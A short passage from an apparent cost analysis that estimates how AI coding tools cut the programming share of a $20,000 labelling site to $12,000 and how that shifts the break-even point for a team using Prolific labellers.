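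The saving also applies only to the programming. If programming accounts for half of the $20,000 and AI tools reduce that half by 80% (both figures are assumptions), the site costs $12,000. A team that keeps its Prolific labellers and halves its discards then breaks even after about 101,000 labels instead of 168,000. If its discards stay the same, it still never breaks even.
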